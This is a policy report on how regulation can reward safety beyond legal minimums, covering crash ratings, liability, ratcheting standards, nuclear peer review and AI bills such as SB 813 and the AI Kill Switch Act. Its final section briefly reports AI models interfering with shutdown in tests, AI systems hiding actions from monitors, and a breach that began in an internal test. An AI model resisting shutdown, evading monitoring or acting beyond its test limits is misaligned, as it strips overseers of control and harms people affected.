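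IIHS then made a good or acceptable passenger-side rating a condition of its highest award for 2018, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). Five of the seven small SUVs in that round earned good ratings, but the Ford Escape rated poor. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that Ford had reinforced the Escape's driver's side for the 2017 model year but not its passenger side. The larger Ford Explorer also rated poor, with 15 inches of intrusion, according to FenderBender's *Crash Tests Reveal Range of Problems for Midsize SUVs*.

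By March 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. The driver's side took up to 11 years to reach that point, and the passenger's side took less than six. Manufacturers had evidently been able to strengthen both sides, and most did once buyers could see a rating for each.

### Whether better ratings save lives

A company could design a car that does well in one laboratory crash but protects people little better on the road. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) checked for this by comparing ratings with driver deaths in real frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of cars with a good small-overlap rating were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one. The reduction was 11 percent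 for an acceptable rating and 5 percent for a marginal one, though the 5 percent reduction was not statistically significant.

Nearly all of the measured benefit therefore came from reaching an acceptable rating. The test probably has a larger effect on the small-overlap crashes it imitates, but federal records do not identify these separately. If they caused a quarter of the deaths in poorly rated cars, and the design changes helped only in those crashes, a 12 percent reduction in all deaths would mean that deaths in small-overlap crashes fell by almost half.

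The evidence is stronger for side crashes. Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011) reported that drivers of cars with good side ratings were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars with poor ratings. Every car in that study had side airbags, so the presence of airbags doesn't explain the difference. Ratings can reward a company for making required or common equipment work better.

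Schumacher and colleagues, who work for IIHS, estimated how many lives its crash tests had saved in total. For each test and year, they calculated:

lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

F is the number of deaths, and E is how much lower the death rate is in cars with a good rating. G is the share of rated cars on the road that have a good rating, and G₀ was that share when the test began. If 1,000 people died in a year, a good rating cut the death rate by 20 percent, and the share had risen from 10 to 60 percent, the formula would give about 114 lives saved.

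The total from 1999 to 2024 was 48,352. The original frontal test accounted for about 24,900 and the side test for 18,200. The driver-side small-overlap test accounted for about 3,600 and the passenger-side test for only 185. Among people wearing seat belts, a good passenger-side rating was associated with a 3 percent lower death rate. The analysis covered all frontal crashes, so it may understate the effect on right-corner crashes, but there is still little direct evidence that the passenger-side test has saved many lives.

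The total is probably too high as an estimate of the effect of ratings alone, because the formula assumes that the share of good cars would not have risen without them. Federal standards, government ratings and ordinary technical progress would probably have raised it somewhat. Schumacher and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing cars with the same main safety equipment, but they did not adjust for the driver's age or the vehicle's weight. Their paper is a preprint that no journal has yet reviewed.

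NHTSA separately estimated that the safety improvements of the previous half-century saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. It attributed most of the lives saved to technologies covered by federal standards. The two estimates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that ratings have added to a much larger benefit from equipment now required in every new car.

### Automatic emergency braking before the mandate

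Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016 IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 manufacturers to promise to install it on at least 95 percent of their new vehicles, by 2023 for lighter vehicles and by 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds. The companies met the final deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

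The promise required only modest braking. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a system had to slow the car by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. A car could therefore qualify by slowing from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the vehicle in front.

Many manufacturers went further than they had promised. In 2019 IIHS began testing how well cars brake for pedestrians, and it later added tests in the dark. In 2024 it replaced its original test of braking for other vehicles with a faster one that also uses a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. IIHS reports that many current systems perform far better than the promise required. Manufacturers may also have been preparing for a federal rule, just as some airlines bought terrain warning systems before they had to.

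Congress ordered that rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year, according to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The main industry group called it "a disastrous decision" and challenged it in court in January 2025. The court paused the case while the new administration reviewed the rule.

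On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that almost all light vehicles already had automatic braking, but that 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the change. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

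According to NHTSA's notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the law would prohibit manufacturers from selling cars they could not certify by the deadline. By contrast, a low rating does not prevent sales. When IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, about nine in ten cars fell short of a good rating but stayed on sale while their manufacturers improved them. A federal standard at the same level would have taken most cars off the market unless manufacturers had a long time to comply.

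### What graded and changing tests add

A manufacturer gains nothing from exceeding a simple pass mark. Grades reward further improvement, but only up to the top grade. Once nearly every car earns a good rating, buyers can no longer use the test to tell cars apart, and the rating works much like a pass mark. The side test had reached this point by 2012, when about 90 percent of rated vehicles earned a good rating. Automotive Fleet put the share at about a third in the test's first two years.

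Top-rated vehicles still had room for improvement. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that most of the test's measurements still predicted drivers' risk of death, although at least three-quarters of the vehicles were already within the good range on them, and suggested requiring stronger results. IIHS introduced a harder side test, with a faster and heavier barrier, and large differences between small SUVs reappeared. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* noted that manufacturers would probably have to strengthen door beams, because the new barrier bent around the pillar they had already reinforced.

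Manufacturers may resist tougher requirements even when a rating is voluntary. NHTSA planned to add pedestrian braking and other technologies to its five-star ratings for 2026 models, but postponed the change by a year after manufacturers asked for more time and complained that very few vehicles would qualify for the top ratings on the original schedule. Having so few top ratings would have made the best cars stand out, but the manufacturers' trade group also represented the companies whose cars would have lost stars.

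Ratings also depend on buyers caring about the result. Buyers have more reason to pay for a stronger passenger side than for brakes that protect pedestrians. A federal standard covers pedestrians whatever buyers prefer, and it applies to models that IIHS has never tested.

Testers also have to learn what to test next. IIHS found the small-overlap problem by studying deaths in cars with good ratings, and cars crash often enough to provide that evidence. Engineers who test blowout preventers have far fewer real failures to learn from, so they would have to find more of the gaps in their tests before an accident.

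## Rules that reward going beyond the minimum

Crash ratings work only while cars' grades differ and buyers care about them. Legislators and regulators have tried other ways to make extra safety worth paying for. Some set a legal minimum that keeps rising, and others change what a company gains or loses by exceeding the minimum.

### A duty with no fixed end point

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase doesn't specify a limit or a device. Its meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether the Coal Board could reasonably have secured an underground road whose side collapsed and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse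 a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, turns this into a calculation. A company may refuse a safety measure if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 25-year life. Each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. At 2003 values for deaths and injuries, eliminating that risk over those 25 years would be worth £9,283. HSE thought the company was unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times that amount in this case, so it might have to spend up to about £93,000.

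Suppose one way of eliminating the risk costs £60,000 and the only alternative costs £150,000. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject both, but under the British test the company must pay for the first. If only the £150,000 method existed, the company could refuse it. But if a new type of sensor later cut the price to £80,000, the company would have to adopt the method, even though the law had not changed. HSE tells its inspectors that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable.

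The duty is demanding in theory. In the earlier spending model, even a firm that bore all the harm from an accident spent $6.9 million on safety and left $1 million of expected harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, the British test would require $9.2 million and leave $0.1 million. The last $2.3 million prevents $0.9 million of expected harm, so an economist might call it wasteful. HSE defends the bias towards safety partly because risk estimates are imprecise, and an underestimate matters more when the danger is great.

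A company also cannot justify weaker safety measures by saying it can't afford better ones, because HSE ignores the size and finances of the business. If several options look affordable, HSE expects the company to choose the safest one whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

### Why companies find the duty uncertain

It is unclear exactly where the duty ends, because HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor and says the courts have given little guidance. UKOPA (2006), the British pipeline industry's association, put the factor at "rarely" more than about 30 in slides for an operators' meeting. In the chemical plant example, a factor of 30 would raise the spending limit from £93,000 to about £278,000. The limit would also triple if the explosion were three times as likely as the company estimated, and HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by that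 much or more.

Arguing about these numbers takes time and expert help, which a small company may struggle to afford. Pipeline operators still do the calculation, and UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) updates the value of preventing a death and the worked examples. (ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the engineers' name for the same test.)

There is a legal objection too. SHP, a British health and safety magazine, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act. Breaking the Act is a crime, and people should be able to tell in advance what is criminal.

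In practice, most companies avoid the calculation. HSE usually compares what a company does with "relevant good practice", such as an approved code for the industry. This makes the duty much cheaper to follow, but it again gives companies a point at which they can stop improving safety, because a company that follows the code will rarely have to justify itself further. HSE tries to limit this by reviewing what it accepts as good practice, and warns that a method used throughout an industry may still not be good enough.

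HSE also accepts that an old plant may remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding a control to an existing plant often costs more than designing it into a new one, and there are fewer years left to benefit from it. This gives owners a reason to keep old plants running, much as the changed-product rule favoured the 737.

The effect of the duty is hard to measure because the duty has covered most British workplaces for half a century, leaving no similar group without it for comparison. The argument that it encourages continued improvement is sound, but there is little evidence of how often it leads companies to do more than the accepted code requires.

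### Keeping liability alive above the minimum

A legislature can also leave the minimum fixed but still allow companies that meet it to be held liable. Compliance then counts as evidence that a company took care, but an injured person can still argue that the company should have done more. This addresses the danger in the spending model that a low minimum reduces the share of harm a company expects to bear.

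American courts generally treat compliance this way in product cases, except where federal law overrides the claim, as it does for many Class III medical devices. They take a similar view of industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

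A California bill, SB 813, shows how much the wording can change. It concerns private organisations that check AI systems, and its treatment of lawsuits went through three stages:

- **March 2025:** a certified AI system gave everyone who made or used it a complete defence against injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct.
- **After amendments in spring 2025:** certification created a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which the injured person could rebut with evidence.
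- **Enacted in September 2026:** an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, in the text published on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) warned that under the first version, a certified developer would have little economic reason to do more than certification required, and that the likely result was a "check-the-box" approach to safety. A company using a certified system would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might help prove intentional misconduct.

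Companies have a reasonable case for more legal certainty. A jury judges a product after an accident, when the missing precaution is obvious, whereas the designer had to choose among hundreds of possible precautions. Two juries may also disagree about the same design. If the legal risk is too unpredictable, a supplier may leave the market, as Galasso and Luo found with implant materials. Supporters of SB 813 argued that legal clarity would help people trust and adopt AI, but the enacted wording provides little clarity. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the wording's exact meaning is unclear, though courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

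The spending model gives a rough estimate of how much expected harm rises when firms get more legal certainty. Suppose the firm's share of the harm, 0.1, comes entirely from lawsuits. If a presumption of due care defeats one claim in five, the share falls to 0.08 and expected harm rises from $10 million to $12.5 million. A defence that defeats nine claims in ten cuts the share to 0.01, the case in which expected harm rose to about $50 million despite a minimum of 3. A modest presumption may be worth the added harm if it keeps useful products on the market, but a complete defence is safe only when the minimum is very high.

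A legislature could also protect compliant companies from punitive damages, which juries add to punish a defendant, while still making them compensate victims. That would remove the least predictable part of their liability and still leave them a reason to prevent injuries.

Credit for an audit encourages extra work only if the audit assesses that work. The enacted California law defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls needed to comply with state law. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". That would have given developers a clearer way to earn credit for work beyond the minimum.

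### Accepting an equivalent or better method

A design rule can block an improvement a company wants to make, as with the trip devices on rubber mills. An equivalence clause lets a company use another method if it can show that the result is at least as safe.

In the United States, an employer can ask OSHA for a permanent variance from a standard, but must prove that its own method protects workers equally well. The FAA used a similar power to accept the Cirrus parachute, and the 2017 rewrite of its small-aircraft rules made alternative methods a normal way to comply. In Britain, HSE does not let a company use cost to argue against good practice unless its alternative is "demonstrated unequivocally to be at least as effective".

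Whether companies use a clause that allows equivalent safety devices depends on how much it costs to prove equivalence. Suppose an equivalent device would save a factory $20,000 a year, but the evidence for its application costs $200,000. The factory would take ten years to recover that cost, while a competitor could copy the accepted device and apply with most of the evidence already available. Stern found a similar disadvantage for the first company to seek approval for a new kind of medical device. Regulators can reduce the cost by publishing the tests that an alternative must pass.

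They also have to define equivalence carefully. A new guard might keep fingers away from a blade as well as the old one but be easier to remove, and testing it in perfect condition would not reveal that difference. Regulators will reject some good ideas for lack of proof if they are strict and accept some bad ones if they are lenient.

An equivalence clause mainly lets a company install something better than the required device, but the company still needs a reason to pay for it.

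### Minimums that rise

Regulators can raise a minimum requirement on dates announced in advance or tie it to the best methods already in use. With a schedule, engineers have time to prepare, and manufacturers can expect that buyers will soon need better equipment. Its success depends on companies believing the dates. NHTSA's proposal to delay its automatic braking deadline by two years would help manufacturers that are behind but also reduce the advantage of those that prepared on time.

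A rule tied to best practice does not require officials to predict how fast technology will improve. The US Clean Air Act, for example, bases minimum standards for toxic air pollution from existing plants on the average performance of the best-performing 12 percent of plants in a large industry. For new plants, the minimum standard is based on the best-controlled similar plant. The Environmental Protection Agency must review each standard at least every eight years.

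Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in the late 1990s, applies a similar idea to the energy efficiency of cars and appliances. Officials base a target for the whole industry, set several years ahead, on the most efficient products on sale. A manufacturer must meet the target on average across the products it sells, so it can keep some less efficient models if others do better. Many products have met or exceeded their targets, but some of that improvement would have happened anyway. Buyers can see efficiency on their electricity bills, whereas they may never find out how well an emergency control works.

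### The ratchet problem

Rules that are raised to match best practice can penalize the company that sets it. Economists studied this problem in Soviet factories, where a manager who beat this year's production target could expect a higher one next year, and so had a reason to produce less than the factory could. A regulated company may likewise hide what its engineers can do, or not attempt an improvement, if success would raise next year's requirement. This is called the ratchet effect because the target rises easily and rarely falls.

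Suppose a company could build a more reliable shutdown system for an extra $1 million a year. Customers would pay an extra $3 million a year for it, but only until a new rule makes every competitor provide the same thing. After that, the company still has the cost but loses the extra revenue. Over five years, the result depends on how soon the rule catches up:

| When the requirement catches up | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Gain or loss |
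|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $3 million | $5 million | −$2 million |
| After 2 years | $6 million | $5 million | +$1 million |
| After 3 years | $9 million | $5 million | +$4 million |
| Not within 5 years | $15 million | $5 million | +$10 million |

If the regulator raises the minimum to match a company's better system after one year, the company does better by keeping the idea to itself. The regulator then sees no evidence that a better system is possible, so the minimum stays low.

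The simplest remedy is for the regulator to promise not to change a requirement for a fixed period. In this example, two years would be enough. But every other company can keep using the less reliable system during that time, so the regulator should keep the period short where the danger is severe.

A regulator can also base the requirement on the average performance of a group of companies. Suppose the 12 best plants in an industry of 100 each release 10 tonnes of a pollutant, and one of them cuts its releases to 4. A limit based on the best plant would fall from 10 to 4, but a limit based on the average of the 12 would fall only to 9.5, so the plant that improved would hardly affect its own future requirement. An average works poorly in an industry of three companies, because each has a large effect on it and all three can see the advantage of holding back.

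Regulators could also give the leading company a reward that lasts after others catch up, such as fewer routine inspections. The FDA's voluntary quality programme offers something close to this.

The ratchet can also benefit companies that sell safety equipment. The FAA's terrain warning rule brought AlliedSignal thousands of new customers, though it also attracted competitors. An airline that had developed the system for its own aircraft would have gained much less. Regulators may therefore learn more about what is possible from suppliers than from the companies that have to buy the equipment, but suppliers have a reason to exaggerate.

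Hidden capability is hard to observe, so nobody knows how much safety work the ratchet prevents. The theory is well established, and firms hold back for a related reason in Lutz and colleagues' model of quality standards. But there is little direct evidence from safety regulation.

### Peer review among nuclear operators

Nuclear operators in the United States have a system that rewards performance above the legal minimum without later making that performance mandatory. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all US nuclear operators belong to it.

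About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies visits each plant. They watch operators at work, interview staff and compare the plant with the industry's best practice. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separately checks whether the plant complies with federal rules.

A good grade has two main rewards. At a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and few want their colleagues to see them near the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a plant that already meets every federal rule can still save money by improving.

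Nuclear companies have unusually strong reasons to help each other. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law can also require every reactor owner to contribute more than $100 million if the damage from an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the operator's own insurance. For decades, most of these companies were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing a good idea.

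The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO repeatedly criticised its management during the 1980s, with too little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power to act when persuasion failed.

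Emergency reactor shutdowns became much less common in the two decades after Three Mile Island. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and companies wanted to avoid the cost of a stopped reactor. These causes are hard to separate because every operator joined INPO at about the same time.

The grades are also confidential. This helps people at a plant speak openly, and it makes the standard for a good grade less likely to become a legal requirement. But residents near a reactor cannot see its grade, and outside researchers cannot easily check whether INPO grades too generously.

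Other industries may find the system hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon accident, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a similar body, separate from their lobbying organisation, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group. Oil companies compete more directly than the nuclear operators did, and have more reason to keep their methods secret.

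### Confidential reports from pilots

A company or worker may keep quiet about a danger for fear of punishment. Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed in 1974, a United Airlines crew also descended too early on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA began a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all submit reports. NASA analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database, and send urgent warnings to people who can fix the problem.

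FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports as evidence against the reporter, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it. But it will not fine the reporter or suspend a licence if:

1. the violation was inadvertent, and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
2. the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
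3. the person can prove that they sent a report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

NASA returns a dated slip from the report as proof that it was filed. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake therefore has a good reason to report it at once, and the report may show that the chart was confusing.

Similarly, an airline that discovers its own violation can usually avoid an FAA fine if it reports the violation before the agency finds out, stops it and agrees on a lasting fix. This gives the airline a reason to look harder for problems before an inspector finds them.

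The NASA system has received more than two million reports, so its protection is attractive enough that people use it. The reports help researchers find hazards that no rule covers, and Porter and Loomis used them this way to study incidents near the ground. The number of reports also depends on how many people know about the system and want its protection, so the reports cannot be used to tell whether flying is getting safer, and their effect on accident rates is uncertain.

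Confidential reporting helps engineers learn what needs fixing, but it does not pay for the work. It suits industries with many near misses. A system that operators rarely use may produce too few reports to reveal a pattern.

### Licensed private regulators

Most of these designs need a regulator that understands the latest methods. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments license private companies to do much of the work of regulating AI. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, an AI company that such a system might regulate. They first proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

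The system would work as follows:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators show that their methods can achieve it and receive a licence.
3. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can later switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and can penalise it.
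5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition among private regulators to produce better tools for checking AI systems. A regulator might, for example, develop software that finds dangerous behaviour in data from self-driving cars. If the software works well and costs little, more companies will hire that regulator.

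Competition among private regulators would encourage better ways of reaching the required result, but would not by itself reward a company for exceeding it. Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency, while the government holds all of them to the same public goals. A regulator that demanded twice the required safety would probably lose its customers to a cheaper one. The government would have to raise the required result over time, which would bring back the ratchet problem.

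The greater danger is that companies will choose whichever regulator is most lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. No government body formally supervised their ratings, and the law largely protected the agencies from liability for mistakes. Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard is the threat of losing a licence. They add that competing regulators may expose a rival that cheats, and that a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 AI companies.

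Checking results works best when failures are common. Suppose companies under a strict regulator would cause one catastrophe every 50 years on average, and those under a lax one would cause two. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in five years is about 90 percent under the strict regulator and 82 percent under the lax one, so the government could not tell from five years of records which regulator was stricter. In Hadfield and Clark's own example, testing whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, a panel of experts judges the regulators' methods. That may be sensible, but the government would still need much of the expertise it hoped to find in the market.

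Competition may also be weak where few companies need regulating. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three AI developers could not support a healthy market of private regulators.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence about lenient auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and normally chose and paid the auditors themselves. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

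California's SB 813 adopts only part of this solution. The state will approve expert AI auditors, called independent verification organisations, and an auditor's pay must not depend on its findings. But the AI company can still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor known to be strict may get less work. BSA, a software industry group, opposed the bill partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that auditors were competent and credible. The law is also much weaker than Hadfield and Clark's proposal because no company has to hire an auditor.

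### Which design answers which problem

These designs address different reasons for stopping at the minimum, so a legislature may need several of them. For example, liability does little for people who cannot prove what went wrong, but confidential reporting or a required test may help uncover the cause.

| Why a company might do less | Design that counters it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
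| It gains nothing from exceeding a fixed limit | A duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable | Weak: the logic is clear, but Britain has no comparison group |
| Compliance protects it from lawsuits | Compliance counts as evidence of care but does not end the case | Moderate: device makers seem to have improved safety when they lost protection, but the data have serious problems |
| The rule names a device and excludes better ones | An equivalence clause or a performance rule | Moderate on approval costs and delays, weak on accidents |
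| The required technology is out of date | A minimum that rises on a schedule or with best practice | Moderate: the newer terrain warnings were better, but other changes also made flying safer |
| Showing what it can do would raise next year's requirement | Fixed periods between changes, or a requirement based on a group of companies | Mostly theoretical |
| Customers cannot see extra safety | Published grades | Strong for cars that improved after new crash tests |
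| Customers have little influence | Peer review linked to insurance costs | Moderate: INPO's methods are plausible, but every nuclear operator joined |
| Effort goes only to what the test measures | Tests that change and cover more hazards | Strong that car makers respond, weaker on lives saved by the passenger-side test |
| Admitting a problem brings punishment | Confidential reporting with limited protection from penalties | Strong that people report, weak on accident rates |
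| The regulator cannot keep up with new methods | Licensed private regulators | Untested as a whole, though a randomised experiment supports independent assignment and payment of auditors |

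## What AI safety laws and bills reward

The AI Kill Switch Act uses few of these designs. It requires large developers to have certain shutdown controls, but leaves the engineering details to a later rule and gives developers little reason to build anything better. However, it does not protect them from lawsuits, which avoids one of the main ways a low minimum can weaken safety incentives.

### The required controls

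The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that sell access to an AI system if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year and developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The definition could include a company that builds its product on another developer's model. In Laufer and colleagues' supply-chain game, suitable safety minimums for both companies worked better than a weak minimum for the specialist alone.

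Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to maintain the ability to:

1. stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output;
2. end users' access to the system;
3. suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
4. shut the system down.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the bill would also require developers to be able to throttle, or slow down, their systems. In the bill's text, throttling is only one of several measures that the Secretary must consider requiring.

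The list in H.R. 9917 is a performance rule, because it sets results and leaves the method to the company. But it sets no maximum stopping time, no limit on how often the controls may fail and no requirement to test them. The mower standard set a three-second limit for stopping, and process plants can specify an integrity level for a shutdown system. Unless the Secretary's rule adds a time limit, a developer that can stop its model in one minute and one that needs six hours might both comply with the bill.

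The missing test could matter as much as the missing time limit. Suppose that a shutdown control develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. By the process engineers' approximation, the control has about a 0.4 percent chance of failing when needed if it is tested every month, and about a 5 percent chance if it is tested every year. AI developers change their software far more often than a refinery changes its valves, so their controls may develop hidden faults more than once every ten years.

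Building the ability to suspend particular users may take the most new work. H.R. 9917 would not by itself have let Anthropic block only foreign nationals in June 2026, because the company had difficulty identifying them. But a developer that can block one dangerous account without losing revenue from its other users has less reason to hesitate in an emergency.

### A rule that the government rewrites every year

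The Secretary would reissue the shutdown rule each year, so the government could add stopping times or tests later. In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated response, such as disabling one dangerous capability or moving users to an earlier version of the model. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a power company relied on an AI model, for example, a sudden stop might cause an accident, so a safe switch to a backup could be more valuable than a faster stop.

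Annual rules could keep the minimum up to date, but they could create the ratchet problem, in which developers hide what they can do. The bill does not direct the Secretary to base the rule on the best developer's system, so the risk depends on how the department uses its power. Ninety days is also a short time to write a technical rule, and a hurried first version might mostly repeat the list in the statute.

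The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, would separately publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. These could include the time limits and tests that the bill lacks. Customers could write the standards into contracts, and a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful developer does. The bill offers no reward for meeting them.

It also exempts from public records laws the nonpublic information that developers submit. This may make developers more open with the government, but it does not help customers tell a reliable shutdown system from a poor one. Car buyers could compare small-overlap ratings, but an AI developer's customers would have to rely on the developer's own claims or insist on testing the system themselves.

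### Fines and the 30-day repair period

A developer that broke the rule could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year. The maximum for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day. These fines give even a large company a reason to comply, but they don't depend on how far it exceeds the minimum. A developer might still build in some extra reliability to avoid falling below the requirement by accident.

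When setting a fine, the Secretary must consider the company's good-faith efforts to comply and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. The first factor rewards a company for trying to meet the minimum requirements, and the second rewards it for looking for its own faults. The FAA similarly treats airlines more leniently when they report their own violations.

The bill also excuses a trivial violation, or a "technical defect" that causes a violation, if someone corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Suppose a monthly test shows that a developer cannot stop its model in one data centre. If the developer repairs the fault in 20 days, it owes nothing. If the repair takes 50 days, the fine could reach $100 million for that period alone. This encourages developers to repair faults quickly and makes testing for them less risky.

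The clause is less helpful if nobody tests the system. A developer might discover a defect only when the system's shutdown control fails in an emergency. Read literally, the clause would excuse that failure too, if the developer fixed the defect within 30 days. The text does not define "technical defect", so the department or a court might decide that it covers only minor faults. A required test would remove much of the problem, because a developer that skipped the test would break the rule whether or not it knew of the defect.

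After a serious incident, the Secretary could issue an emergency order requiring a developer to use any of the four controls. The developer must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out the order, and the department must then verify this. A developer with a badly designed system could argue that a slow shutdown was the fastest one practicable. The department could investigate earlier, but the text requires a check only after an order. Automatic blowout preventers had the same weakness before the Macondo accident.

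### Incidents during tests

The bill requires a company to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. These incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, including the interference with shutdown that researchers have already observed from AI models in some tests.

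The exclusion makes sense because developers might run easier tests if every alarming result led to a government report and a possible emergency order. Under the bill, a developer can look for dangerous behaviour without increasing its legal exposure. But the exclusion also gives developers a reason to describe risky work as testing, and the bill is unclear about what happens when a test exceeds its intended limits.

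The Hugging Face breach might have fallen outside the bill for two reasons. It began in an internal test, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out. A narrower exclusion could protect test results but still require a report when a model affects a computer outside the test.

### Lawsuits and the risk of a backfire

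The introduced text does not make a developer that complies immune from lawsuits, or require a court to presume that it took due care. An injured person could still argue that a reasonable developer would have built a faster or more reliable shutdown system. In the spending model, the rule would not directly reduce the share of harm the developer expects to bear. This makes a backfire less likely than under the first version of California's SB 813, which offered a complete defence.

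The protection is uncertain because the bill does not expressly preserve lawsuits either. If the Secretary ordered a developer to slow a model, and a victim later sued because the developer had not shut it down, the developer might argue that the federal order overrode the state claim. Courts would have to settle such cases one at a time unless Congress added a clause preserving state claims.

The requirement could also backfire in ways unrelated to the courts. Customers might take compliance as proof that a model is safe, or a developer might move its best engineers from preventing dangerous behaviour to building the required controls. The risk of diverting engineers seems modest for the four controls on the list, since companies that sell AI over the internet already need to manage accounts and stop their servers. It would grow if a later rule required expensive shutdown equipment but gave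 developers no credit for making emergencies rarer.

### The bill's prospects

H.R. 9917 was still in committee in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3. If it doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to introduce it again. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in November, which may help him get a vote on the bill in the next Congress.

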